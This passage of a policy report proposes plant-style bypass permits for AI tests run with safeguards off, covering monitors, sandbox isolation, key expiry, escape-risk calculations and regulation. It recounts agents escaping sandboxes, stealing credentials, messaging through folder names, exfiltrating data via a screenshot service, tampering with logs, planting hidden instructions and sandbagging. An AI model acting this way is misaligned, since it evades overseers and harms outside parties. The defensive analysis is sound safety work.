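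Chevron requires its staff to consider alternatives before they bypass a safeguard. In an AI evaluation, one such alternative is a stored copy of web pages, which lets an agent look up documentation but gives it no live website to attack. The copy has to be read-only. In May, agents used OpenAI's earlier web cache, which could reach live sites, to set up a relay on Hugging Face and send a Google search through it.

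Evaluators could apply the same rule to classifiers, production prompts and tool-call review. Each request would state the question the test is meant to answer, because that determines which safeguards would interfere with the test. A tester has to turn off the classifiers to find out whether a model can write browser exploits, but doesn't have to give the model internet access. "Measuring maximum capability" is too vague a reason, since it could justify removing almost any safeguard.

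Requiring a permit for every test would waste a lot of time. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Securing AI testing environments* for higher-risk tests, where agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. A developer could reasonably require a permit only when a test combines reduced safeguards with an agent that can do any of these things. A chatbot that answers written questions with its classifiers off may produce dangerous text, but it can't break into a server by itself, so a standing written procedure would probably be enough. One permit could cover a batch of similar runs.

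### Testing the compensating measures

Before a plant bypasses a safety device, staff must show that temporary protection is in place. Anthropic has similar rules for testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. It follows these rules in its own evaluations and has asked every outside organisation that runs such tests to commit to them.

The tester first has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then has it try to escape. The tester instructs the model to stop and report if it gets out. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The tester must also verify the network isolation before every evaluation and keep the keys for accessing the model outside the sandbox.

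The classifiers would probably block an escape attempt, so the tester has to turn them off for this step too. This makes the escape attempt a safeguards-off run, and possibly the riskiest one. Testers should have a permit for it from the start instead of treating it as preparation.

A model's failure to escape is good evidence that the sandbox is secure only if the model tried hard. GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some safety research, and a model that held back in the same way would make a weak sandbox look strong. To check for this, the tester could plant a known weakness and see whether the model reports it. If it doesn't, its failure to find other weaknesses is very weak evidence that none exist.

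Testing a sandbox's design once is also not enough. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach something outside. But it did find that models had exploited mistakes staff made in setting up various sandboxes, though none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Anthropic built a live monitoring classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's partners must also give their monitors the scope of the exercise, because a monitor can't otherwise distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anyone else.

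A tester can measure how well such a monitor works by planting out-of-scope actions in harmless practice runs. If the monitor catches all 30 planted actions, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence, because a monitor that misses 9.5% of such actions would still catch all 30 about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it catches 300 out of 300, the miss rate is probably no higher than 1%.

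A monitor's miss rate matters in a large test. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs at AISI. At that rate, a model would go out of scope in about 42 runs of a 200-run test. A monitor that missed 10% of these would let about four through, while one that missed 1% would probably catch them all. Real agents may be harder to catch than planted examples, so the tester should treat these figures as optimistic.

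People outside would be harmed only if the sandbox also failed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing in each of those 42 runs and that the monitor independently misses 1% of escapes. The chance of at least one undetected escape is about 0.4%. If an agent that escapes can also switch off the monitor, the chance rises to about 34%.

That second case is realistic because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security tool in July. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk jobs, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computing cluster. It is also adding controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. A monitor needs similar separation from the agents it watches.

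Anthropic and AISI both now check that tasks are solvable, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for a way round them. The check is easy if whoever wrote the task also wrote a working solution. It is much harder for tasks based on real software flaws that nobody has managed to exploit. A developer may still want to include some of these tasks, because it would be important to know if a model succeeded. The developer could run them separately, with a shorter time limit and a working way for the agent to give up.

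Clear limits in the prompt are worth including, but they shouldn't count as a compensating measure on their own. The Australian guidance cautions against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. In Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5, a reminder of the scope often stopped working within a few turns.

### Who approves the test

OpenAI is clarifying who can pause an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart after a model misbehaves. It already decides job by job whether the models involved in the July incident may run again. An industrial plant would require the same kind of approval before the first run.

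OpenAI has senior bodies that could set the policy on which tests need a permit and who may sign one. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders from across the company, assesses whether safeguards are adequate, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Both are probably too senior to approve every batch of runs.

The person who approves a bypass should be outside the test team and shouldn't have a release date that depends on the result. But independence is of limited use if the approver doesn't know enough. At Sterigenics, the supervisor who approved the bypass shared the technicians' misunderstanding of the gas washes. At OpenAI, the leaders handling the response in early July didn't know about the agents' message board.

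A permit could require the test team to list every recent alert from the same environment and any earlier out-of-scope actions by related models. If OpenAI's leaders had received such a list before the restart on 7 July, they would have learned that staff had seen agents communicating in late May and again on 27 June. They might still have approved the restart, but they would have had reason to ask about more than the package server.

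Approvers also need to take warnings seriously. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its system for reviewing training environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train models. Its automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An evaluator could require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check a sample of dismissals.

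Approval is more complicated when an outside company runs the test. The developer turns off the classifiers and the tester often builds the sandbox, so neither may see the whole configuration. Anthropic and Irregular missed the same open internet connection. If the developer and tester signed a single permit naming one person responsible for each network connection, it would at least be clear who had to check it.

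Giving outside testers access to models creates its own security risks. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that these risks were poorly mapped and inadequately standardised, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to help the industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but doesn't seek to impose requirements. A common permit form would be a fairly easy place to start.

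### A completed permit

In this fictional example, a developer wants to know whether its new model, M4, can write browser exploits. The last column gives the basis for each entry.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can M4 turn known browser flaws into working attacks, without human help, in at least 20% of attempts? At that rate, company policy requires stronger safeguards before release. | Plant rules |
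| Safeguards removed, and why | Cyber classifiers on inputs and outputs, because they would block the exploits that the test asks for | Plant rules |
| Alternative considered | Exempting only the test's targets. Rejected because the classifiers cannot yet distinguish them from other machines. | Plant rules |
| Safeguards kept | Safety training; review of risky tool calls, using a list of permitted targets; sandbox; no internet; limits on staff access | Sandbox and network limits: Anthropic. Others: suggestion |
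| Model and harness | M4, build 12; harness version 3.1; at most six hours per run | Plant rules |
| Tasks | 100 tasks, each with a solution that its builder has tested | Anthropic; AISI |
| Limits in the prompt | Attack only the assigned program. Do not contact any other machine. If the task cannot be completed, report this and stop. | Anthropic |
| Compensating measures | Live monitor that blocks out-of-scope actions; second network block, run by another team; a trained person on duty throughout | Monitor: Anthropic. Second block: OpenAI. Person on duty: plant rules |
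| Proof that they work | M4 found the planted weakness but did not escape. Monitor caught 300 of 300 planted actions. Staff checked the network from every machine. Shutdown drill took four minutes. | Escape test and network check: Anthropic. Drill: Australian guidance. Planted weakness and actions: suggestion |
| Requester | Head of cyber testing | Plant rules |
| Approver | Security manager with no role in M4's release, who has read all alerts from this environment since the last permit | Plant rules |
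| Number of runs | 200, with no more than 20 at once | Suggestion |
| Start and expiry | Monday 09:00 to Thursday 09:00, or the end of the 200th run if earlier | Plant rules |
| Stop one run | Monitor flags any out-of-scope action | Anthropic |
| Stop all runs | Contact with an outside system; messages between runs; altered records; failure of the monitor or either network block; nobody answers an alarm within ten minutes | Last condition: adapted from OpenAI. Others: suggestion |
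| Log location | Storage that agents cannot reach, with commands recorded outside the sandbox | Plant rules |
| Restoration check | Test keys no longer work; classifiers block a sample exploit request; staff have deleted the sandboxes, found no new accounts or files elsewhere, and accounted for all runs | Plant rules |

Running 200 six-hour runs, 20 at a time, takes 60 hours. A 72-hour permit leaves 12 hours for interruptions. The total exposure is up to 1,200 hours of agent activity.

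A time limit alone would be a poor control because a developer can run many agents at once. Under a 60-hour permit, 10,000 agents could work for a combined 600,000 hours, or about 68 years. Evaluators should therefore also limit the number of runs and add up agent-hours across permits, as a plant should add up each device's hours in bypass.

The number of runs should depend on how precise the answer needs to be. If M4 succeeded in 20% of 200 runs, the margin of error would be roughly 5.5 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because each task is run twice. Quadrupling the runs would only halve the margin. If M4 succeeded in 30 of the first 50 runs on a representative mix of tasks, the developer would already know that the rate was well above 20% and could end the test, just as a plant should end a bypass when the job is done.

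The log has to be outside the agents' reach because agents may try to tamper with it, as OpenAI's agents did with records of their own work. A record made by the machine that runs the sandbox is harder to falsify, though an agent that breaks out onto that machine might still be able to falsify it. Copying each entry to a separate system as it arrives would help protect against this.

### Making the permit expire

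An evaluator can enforce a permit's expiry by linking it to the credentials the test needs. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. In changes to its general security manual, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends that software use short-lived credentials issued as needed and that separate workloads never share them. On OpenAI's package server, by contrast, many research jobs had used the same login.

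For M4, this could work as follows. When the approver signs the permit, a key server records the model version, the number of runs and the expiry time. The harness requests a separate key for each run and keeps it outside the sandbox. Each key gives access to M4 without classifiers for ten minutes. Before issuing another key for a run, the server checks that the permit is still open and that the run is within its six-hour limit. It issues no keys after 09:00 on Thursday, so every remaining run loses access to M4 by 09:10. To end all access by 09:00, the server would make the last keys expire sooner.

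Cutting off the model is the most reliable way to stop an agent, because the model chooses each of the agent's actions. Revoking other credentials is much less reliable if the agent can create new ones. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the package server that gave an ordinary login administrator rights. They later obtained access tokens that were valid for a year, and on 19 July other agents used a stolen signing key to make themselves administrators again. The key server and its signing key therefore have to be on a system that the agents under test can't reach.

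An expired key also doesn't stop an agent that can run a model some other way. The agent might have stolen credentials for another company's model, or the test might involve an open-weight model on the tester's own computers. For an open-weight model, the tester could have the server shut down those computers when the permit expires.

This design also makes it harder to turn off safeguards by accident. A request without a permit key would go to the normal version of M4, with its classifiers on. Anthropic is building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Short-lived keys for each run would also be harder to leave available for later use than passwords, such as the supervisors' logins that Bayer's operators used.

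Automatic expiry is easier to accept in an AI test than during a plant repair, where it might shut down production. In an AI test, the main loss is unfinished runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest range had a median cost of $168, so cutting off 20 such runs just before they finished would waste about $3,400. The harness could also save each run's progress so that the team could resume the run under a new permit.

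If the team needs more time, it should have to ask the same independent approver, who would review the log before deciding. A test delayed by slow computers may only need another day, but the approver should look more closely if the delay is due to the monitor repeatedly ending runs.

### Stopping a test early

OpenAI has a 30-minute rule for pausing an activity after a serious alarm, and is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded. This default is sensible because it requires someone to give a reason for continuing. It might have changed the outcome on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the run continue.

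A permit can settle some of these decisions in advance, when nobody is under pressure to finish the test. In the M4 example, a single out-of-scope action ends only the run where it occurs. Messages between runs stop the whole test, because they show that the sandboxes aren't separate and other agents may already have received help. A failed monitor also stops the whole test, just as a plant should end a bypass if the operator watching the tank has to leave.

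Too many false alarms would make these rules hard to follow. If the monitor raised one false alarm per 100 hours of agent activity, the M4 test would lose up to about 12 of its 200 runs, which is tolerable. With 10,000 agents running at once, the same monitor would raise 100 false alarms an hour. No team could investigate each one within 30 minutes, and staff would probably start to ignore them. A very large test therefore needs either a far more accurate monitor or a rule that automatically ends flagged runs.

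The Australian guidance also recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures. OpenAI's slow and incomplete shutdown in July suggests that such tests are worthwhile. The company is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations by job type, agent type or task.

The M4 team could run a drill by starting 20 harmless runs, triggering the shutdown and timing how long the last request to M4 takes to end. The drill should include the people who will be on duty at night, since they may have to do a real shutdown. The team should also check that every running copy of the model is on the list the shutdown tool uses, because the tool can't stop copies that aren't listed.

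### Confirming that the safeguards are back

A plant tests a safety device after a repair because a closed work order doesn't prove that the device works. For M4, a tester could use the evaluation harness to send an exploit request that the classifiers normally block. If M4 answers, some part of the system is still using the test configuration. The tester should also try an expired key.

Agents may leave behind accounts or scripts that keep working after the model has stopped. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. At Hugging Face, agents had installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds. Such a script could keep running after the agent that installed it had stopped.

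Material left behind by one test can also affect the next. The agents that regained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July used signing-key material and code left by earlier agents running on a different model. An evaluator should therefore finish the restoration check before issuing another permit for the same environment. The simplest approach is to delete every sandbox and rebuild it from a clean copy, but the team still has to check any shared services that the agents could reach.

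The check should also cover the number of runs. If the key server issued keys for 200 runs and the log contains 197, the team has to find the missing three before it closes the permit. OpenAI is adding automated tests of whether its research controls work as intended, and these could catch a safeguard that staff forgot to restore. A final check by a person would still be useful, because an automated test will only cover the safeguards that someone thought to include.

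### What should trigger a fresh review

An approval can become outdated, as AISI's judgement about open internet access did. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. By 1 October, it had tightened its internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and was able to resume most of its evaluation work. It has also worked on how it makes decisions about risk, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

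A permit that names an exact model version would prevent an old judgement from carrying over unnoticed to a new version. But developers produce many versions of a model during training, and a full review of each could easily become a formality. They could first test each new version briefly on a closed network. If it does no better than the version on the permit, the approver could extend the permit after a brief check. If it does much better, or completes a task that no earlier model could, it would need a full review.

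The short test won't catch every important change. As an experiment, Anthropic gave a model extra training in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the earlier version did not misbehave as much. A new version could therefore be more likely to leave the scope of a test even if it is no better at hacking, so a major change in training should also trigger a full review.

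A new harness is another reason for one. The Australian Signals Directorate cites recent cyber benchmark results as evidence that a well-designed harness can matter as much to an agent's capability as the model. A large increase in the time or computing power allowed for each run is also a reason, because OpenAI's agents became more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked.

Changes to the environment are easier to miss because each may look harmless. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a security gap. Plants deal with this through management of change. Anthropic did something similar for its training environments in April. It froze all changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and incorrect settings. Each environment it fixed had to pass a new review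 before returning to use. An evaluator could apply the same rule to its sandboxes and package servers, so that a change to either would suspend every permit that relied on it.

Serious incidents at other organisations should also trigger a review. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations within two days of OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face attack, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a public notice on 24 July about the attack. The out-of-scope activity at AISI began the next day, in a test that included one of the models involved in the attack, with its classifiers off and open internet access. A review that week might have led AISI to cut off internet access before the activity began.

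## Where the comparison with process plants fails

Plant engineers wrote their bypass rules for equipment that fails at random and for dangerous events that happen whether or not a safety device is working, but an AI agent can look for the missing protection. Evaluators also know much less than plant engineers about how often their barriers fail, can't always make things safe by stopping a test, and seldom have to answer to an inspector. Some of these differences are reasons to make the rules stricter for evaluations than for plants. Others suggest that a permit would help less than it does in a refinery.

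### Agents that look for a way out

Bypassing the shut-off valve on a petrol tank doesn't make anyone more likely to overfill it. The earlier calculation, in which 60 hours of bypass more than doubled a safety function's yearly failure probability, assumed that a bypass has no such effect. In a safeguards-off test, the tester turns off the classifiers and then sets the agent a hard hacking task, which increases the demand on the barriers that remain.

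Agents also find routes that people are unlikely to think of blocking. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent put a web page containing a small program into a very long link and had an outside screenshot service open it. The service's browser ran the program, which fetched data from Hugging Face and displayed it on the page. The agent then read the data from the screenshot the service sent back. An engineer can list the ways a valve might stick, but a list of ways to move data past a network barrier would probably have missed this one.

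Some plant accidents aren't random, independent events either. At Bayer, the bypass itself created the danger by letting in the waste that caused the explosion. Plants also face intelligent opponents. In 2017, hackers installed malware known as Triton in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, an attack nobody could have predicted from the failure rates of valves and sensors. Since its 2016 edition, IEC 61511 has required a security assessment of safety systems as well as reliability calculations.

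Evaluators could treat an agent the way plant operators treat an intruder. They would attack the sandbox before relying on it, as Anthropic now does, and wouldn't assume that a route is safe just because no agent has used it yet. Plant rules about who approves a bypass and what replaces the missing protection don't depend on failures being random, so they still apply fairly well to agents. Time limits apply less well, because hours are a poor measure of how many chances an agent gets.

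### The risk over many runs

AISI's July incident gives a rough starting figure. Agents went out of scope in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8%. Suppose that agents attempt an out-of-scope action in 8% of the runs in a new test, and that the one remaining barrier fails in 1% of those attempts (an invented figure). The chance of an escape in any single run is then 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008, or one in 1,250. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is

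1 − (1 − 0.0008)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If attempts were 100 times rarer, the chance would be about 0.8%.

| Number of runs | Chance of an escape if agents try in 8% of runs | Chance of an escape if agents try in 0.08% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 8% |

A second barrier that independently stopped 99% of attempts would reduce the risk as much as making attempts 100 times rarer. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that a production prompt and harness can make attempts rarer by about that much. A developer who did both could bring the chance of any attempt succeeding over 1,000 runs down to about 0.008%, but only if the same failure couldn't defeat both measures.

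The 8% figure comes from only 122 runs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. It is also an average over very different models. At Mythos 5's rate of 21%, the chance of an escape over 1,000 runs would be 88%, while at GPT-5.6 Sol's 3% it would be 26%. AISI's agents also had an open internet connection. Behind a closed network, agents might try to get out less often because they find no route out, or more often because the network blocks tools they would use.

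Plants limit how long a safeguard can be bypassed because a dangerous event could happen at any time. In an evaluation, each run gives another agent a chance to cause one, so a thousand six-hour runs carry the same 55% risk in this calculation whether the developer does them in one evening or over a year. The example permit therefore limits the number of runs as well as the hours.

It also limits how many runs can go on at once. In a batch of 20 runs, there is an 81% chance that at least one agent will attempt something out of scope, but only a 1.6% chance that one will escape. If the monitor reports failed attempts as well as successful ones, staff will probably get a warning from the first batch and can correct the task or the prompt before the next. If a developer starts all 1,000 runs together, the warning will come too late to use.

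### When one run helps another

The formula assumes that an agent's actions in one run don't affect other runs. This assumption failed at OpenAI when one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files and agents in separate evaluations reproduced the technique.

Resetting the environment doesn't necessarily solve this. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server, agents made a new message board by writing messages in folder names. Their model had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, so it may have learned from those earlier runs that agents could communicate through the server. If so, deleting every sandbox between batches would not have removed that knowledge.

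An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. At the 8% rate, a thousand runs would include about 80 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the barrier, the chance of at least one escape is about 55%, as before. But if every failed attempt leaves notes that raise the next agent's chance by 0.1 percentage points, the 80th attempt has nearly a 9% chance of success, and the chance of at least one escape rises to about 98%.

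Dependence can also make an escape less likely but far more serious. Suppose the 1% is the chance that the barrier has a flaw that every determined agent will find. The chance of any escape is then only about 1%, but if the flaw exists, all 80 agents get out. The average number of escapes is still 0.8, as in the independent case. A developer who looked only at the chance of a first escape would think this test much safer, even though 80 agents could do far more damage together than one. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, is closer to this case than to a single unlucky run.

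Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. When a plant installs duplicate devices, engineers often make the rough assumption that between 1% and 10% of failures will disable all the devices together. That assumption comes from long experience with equipment. Evaluators have no such experience with agents, so they would do better to remove the connections between runs than to estimate their effect. Separate credentials and read-only package servers are fairly easy ways to start.

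### Little data on new models

Offshore oil companies have pooled records of equipment failures since the 1980s, in a project called OREDA. Those records are useful for new valves because they are similar enough to older ones. Records of older AI models' behaviour are not useful for new models in this way. When Anthropic simulated jobs that were impossible to complete without leaving the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did. Someone who used the first model's record to predict how often the second would try to escape would have guessed far too high. The next such prediction might be too low, which would be more dangerous.

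Testing can't fill the gap quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a barrier fails in no more than 0.1% of attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The developer may have a new model before the tester finishes, and an escape test on the old model is weak evidence of how the same barrier would hold against a model that is better at hacking.

Plant data can mislead too. The refinery heater that was expected to need a shutdown once in 30 years needed one five times in five years. Engineers handle this kind of doubt by leaving unproven protections out of their risk calculations. Evaluators can do the same with a new model's good behaviour by assuming that the agent tries to escape in every run. If there is one barrier and it fails 1% of the time, at least one escape in 1,000 runs is almost certain. With two independent barriers that each fail 1% of the time, the chance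 is about 10%, and with three it is 0.1%.

This standard is demanding, and most tests in 2026 would not have met it. It is probably too strict for a small model with a short history of harmless mistakes. It seems about right for a model that might be able to attack hardened systems without help, because the developer won't know how the model behaves until after the test.

### Stopping a run doesn't undo it

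If a tank is filling too fast, closing the inlet valve stops the flow, and the petrol already in the tank stays there. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, but by then its agents had already acted on the outside world. They had sent messages and files to real people through a file-transfer service. They had also tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might find them and carry them out. Those instructions could have kept working after the agent that wrote them had stopped.

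AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models and began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. Some effects can't be reversed, since nobody can make a stranger forget a password or prove that no copy of a stolen file exists.

Plants don't always have a simple safe state either. By the evening of the Bayer explosion, closing the feed valve would not have removed the methomyl already in the vessel. At Formosa, nobody could control the vinyl chloride once it had filled the building. Operators could safely shut down either plant only while the dangerous material was still where it belonged. Similarly, the tester in an AI evaluation can delete everything and start again until something leaves the sandbox.

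Evaluators can prepare for an agent reaching outside systems by recording everything that leaves the test network, so that they know whom to contact. They can also arrange in advance how to reach the security teams at the services an agent is most likely to use. These steps would shorten the clean-up, but they wouldn't protect people during the hours before anyone noticed. That is a reason to put more effort into preventing a first outside contact than a plant would put into preventing a minor leak.

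### Approvals that become routine

A work permit can be complete and still fail to protect anyone. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the night crew had started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed a relief valve from its pipework. The valve work had its own permit, but staff often departed from the platform's written permit procedure.

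Following the procedure isn't always enough. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger the *normalisation of deviance*. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers analysed it each time, judged it acceptable and approved the next flight, and they came to expect damage that would once have stopped a launch. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules, so requiring another signature would have made little difference.

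AISI's decision to keep the internet open as models improved fits this description quite well. Anthropic's reviewers, who dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, may be another example. OpenAI's case fits less well, because the leaders who handled the response in July hadn't heard about the agents' message board. They couldn't have come to accept a warning they never received, so part of OpenAI's problem was closer to Piper Alpha's.

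Permits could make this worse. A large developer might need dozens a week, and almost all of the requests would be safe to approve. An approver who hasn't refused one for months will probably read the next less carefully. The approver also works for the same company as the test team, and both know that a delayed test can delay a release.

Technical enforcement deals with part of the problem. A key server like the one in the M4 example would stop a tired manager from informally letting an expired test continue. But technical controls don't help people decide what to permit. The server would issue keys for any signed permit, including a foolish one, just as the control system at Sterigenics accepted the supervisor's password.

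An outside approver would have less reason to rush the decision itself. The closest arrangement to this so far is a pilot that began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for models that try to subvert their own controls during training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under.

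That last right is valuable because the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to accept limits on what they could examine. But many safety researchers think the programme is too restricted, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise.

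An assessor who studies models for four months also differs from someone who must agree before a test starts. OpenAI could narrow this gap by letting the assessors read every permit and publish how many its approvers refused. Zero refusals after several hundred permits would be worrying. The assessors could also submit a few permits with deliberate faults, such as a missing network check, to see whether the approvers notice. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images.

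### The cost of delay and weaker tests

Many evaluators would object that this caution also does harm, because dangerous abilities exist whether or not anyone measures them. If an argument over a permit had delayed the tests that alarmed OpenAI about Astra in early August, staff might have kept using the model with less monitoring.

Weaker tests could be worse than late ones because they give false reassurance. AISI allowed internet access partly because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI might not have found out in July how far Mythos 5 would go to deceive someone if it had run the test on a sealed network with no real people to contact. Researchers later reproduced similar behaviour in simulations, but by then they knew what to look for.

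This objection is strong, because the reckless parts of the July tests were also the useful parts, and a good permit system would have prevented people from learning some of what they learned. But the agents attacked strangers who had never agreed to take part, and interesting results are a weak defense of an experiment on the public. When a safe test can't measure an ability, the developer can assume that the model has it, as OpenAI has already done in cases of doubt.

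If every developer did this, a model whose tests were delayed would stay classified as dangerous until someone finished them. The delay would then mostly affect the developer, by postponing the release, so the developer would have a good reason to employ enough approvers. Slower development also leaves more time for testing. OpenAI said in August that it would slow its pace while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

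The argument is weaker for models that are already public. AISI can't delay the release of an open-weight model while it completes a permit, and defenders need to know quickly what attackers can now do. A sensible compromise would be to allow short runs on a closed network immediately, under a standing permit, and require a full review only for long runs or wider access.

Accidents cause delays as well. After its July incident, AISI took about two months to resume most of its evaluation work. If a permit added two days to each test, AISI could run about 30 tests, one after another, before permits caused as much delay.

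### What could bind evaluators

A refinery that ignores its own bypass rules may be inspected. Inspection doesn't guarantee good practice. BSEE found problems on five offshore platforms that were all under a binding rule, but it could discover them because it had the right to go aboard and look at the records. No regulator routinely inspects AI evaluations, and most of the rules that developers follow are their own. In September, a coalition of campaign groups described the companies' transparency commitments as "ultimately only voluntary" and asked for mandatory, independent audits in a letter to the US Senate published by ARI (2026).

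California is trying to use existing law. On 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and tests models, and that it ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

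These are allegations, and no ruling had been reported by early December. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also cites the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for instance by counting misleading statements. The other remedies he seeks matter more. He wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to its practices. Such an order could in principle require something like a permit for each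 safeguards-off test.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure. If that argument succeeds, voluntary rules will become partly binding, much as an American plant that adopts an engineering standard can be penalised for departing from it. This would encourage developers to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones. Their lawyers may also worry about permit logs, which could help the defendant by showing careful checks or help the state by showing ignored warnings. Requiring every developer to keep the same log would remove the temptation to keep a worse one.

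In a separate suit, four advocacy groups go further by seeking an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. If a court accepted that argument, better paperwork for evaluations would hardly be enough.

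Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on advanced AI, none of which was law in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Provision most relevant to safeguards-off tests |
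|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill; not passed | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations regime, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate; not passed | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a developer can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Testing before internal use; emergency orders to halt; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

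A rule that applies at release would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of it. With incident reporting, a regulator would at least have learned of the attack afterwards. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, included both reporting and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

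The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the test itself, though lawyers could argue about whether an evaluation counts as internal deployment. Its liability rule might have the most practical effect. If an escape would cost outsiders $10 million and a developer planned 1,000 runs with the 55% risk calculated earlier, the developer would expect to pay at least $5.5 million. A second barrier would reduce that to about $80,000, making it worth buying at almost any realistic price.

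Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. All three sponsors will also almost certainly have to start again, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bills it hasn't passed will lapse. In the meantime, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could ask to see how a company decides to switch off safeguards, even if no law requires the company to keep a record.

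California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers. Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how the law defines one. As passed in 2025, California's law required developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. It also covered a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

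The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Signatories of the voluntary code of practice, which also calls for tests with few mitigations, agree to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

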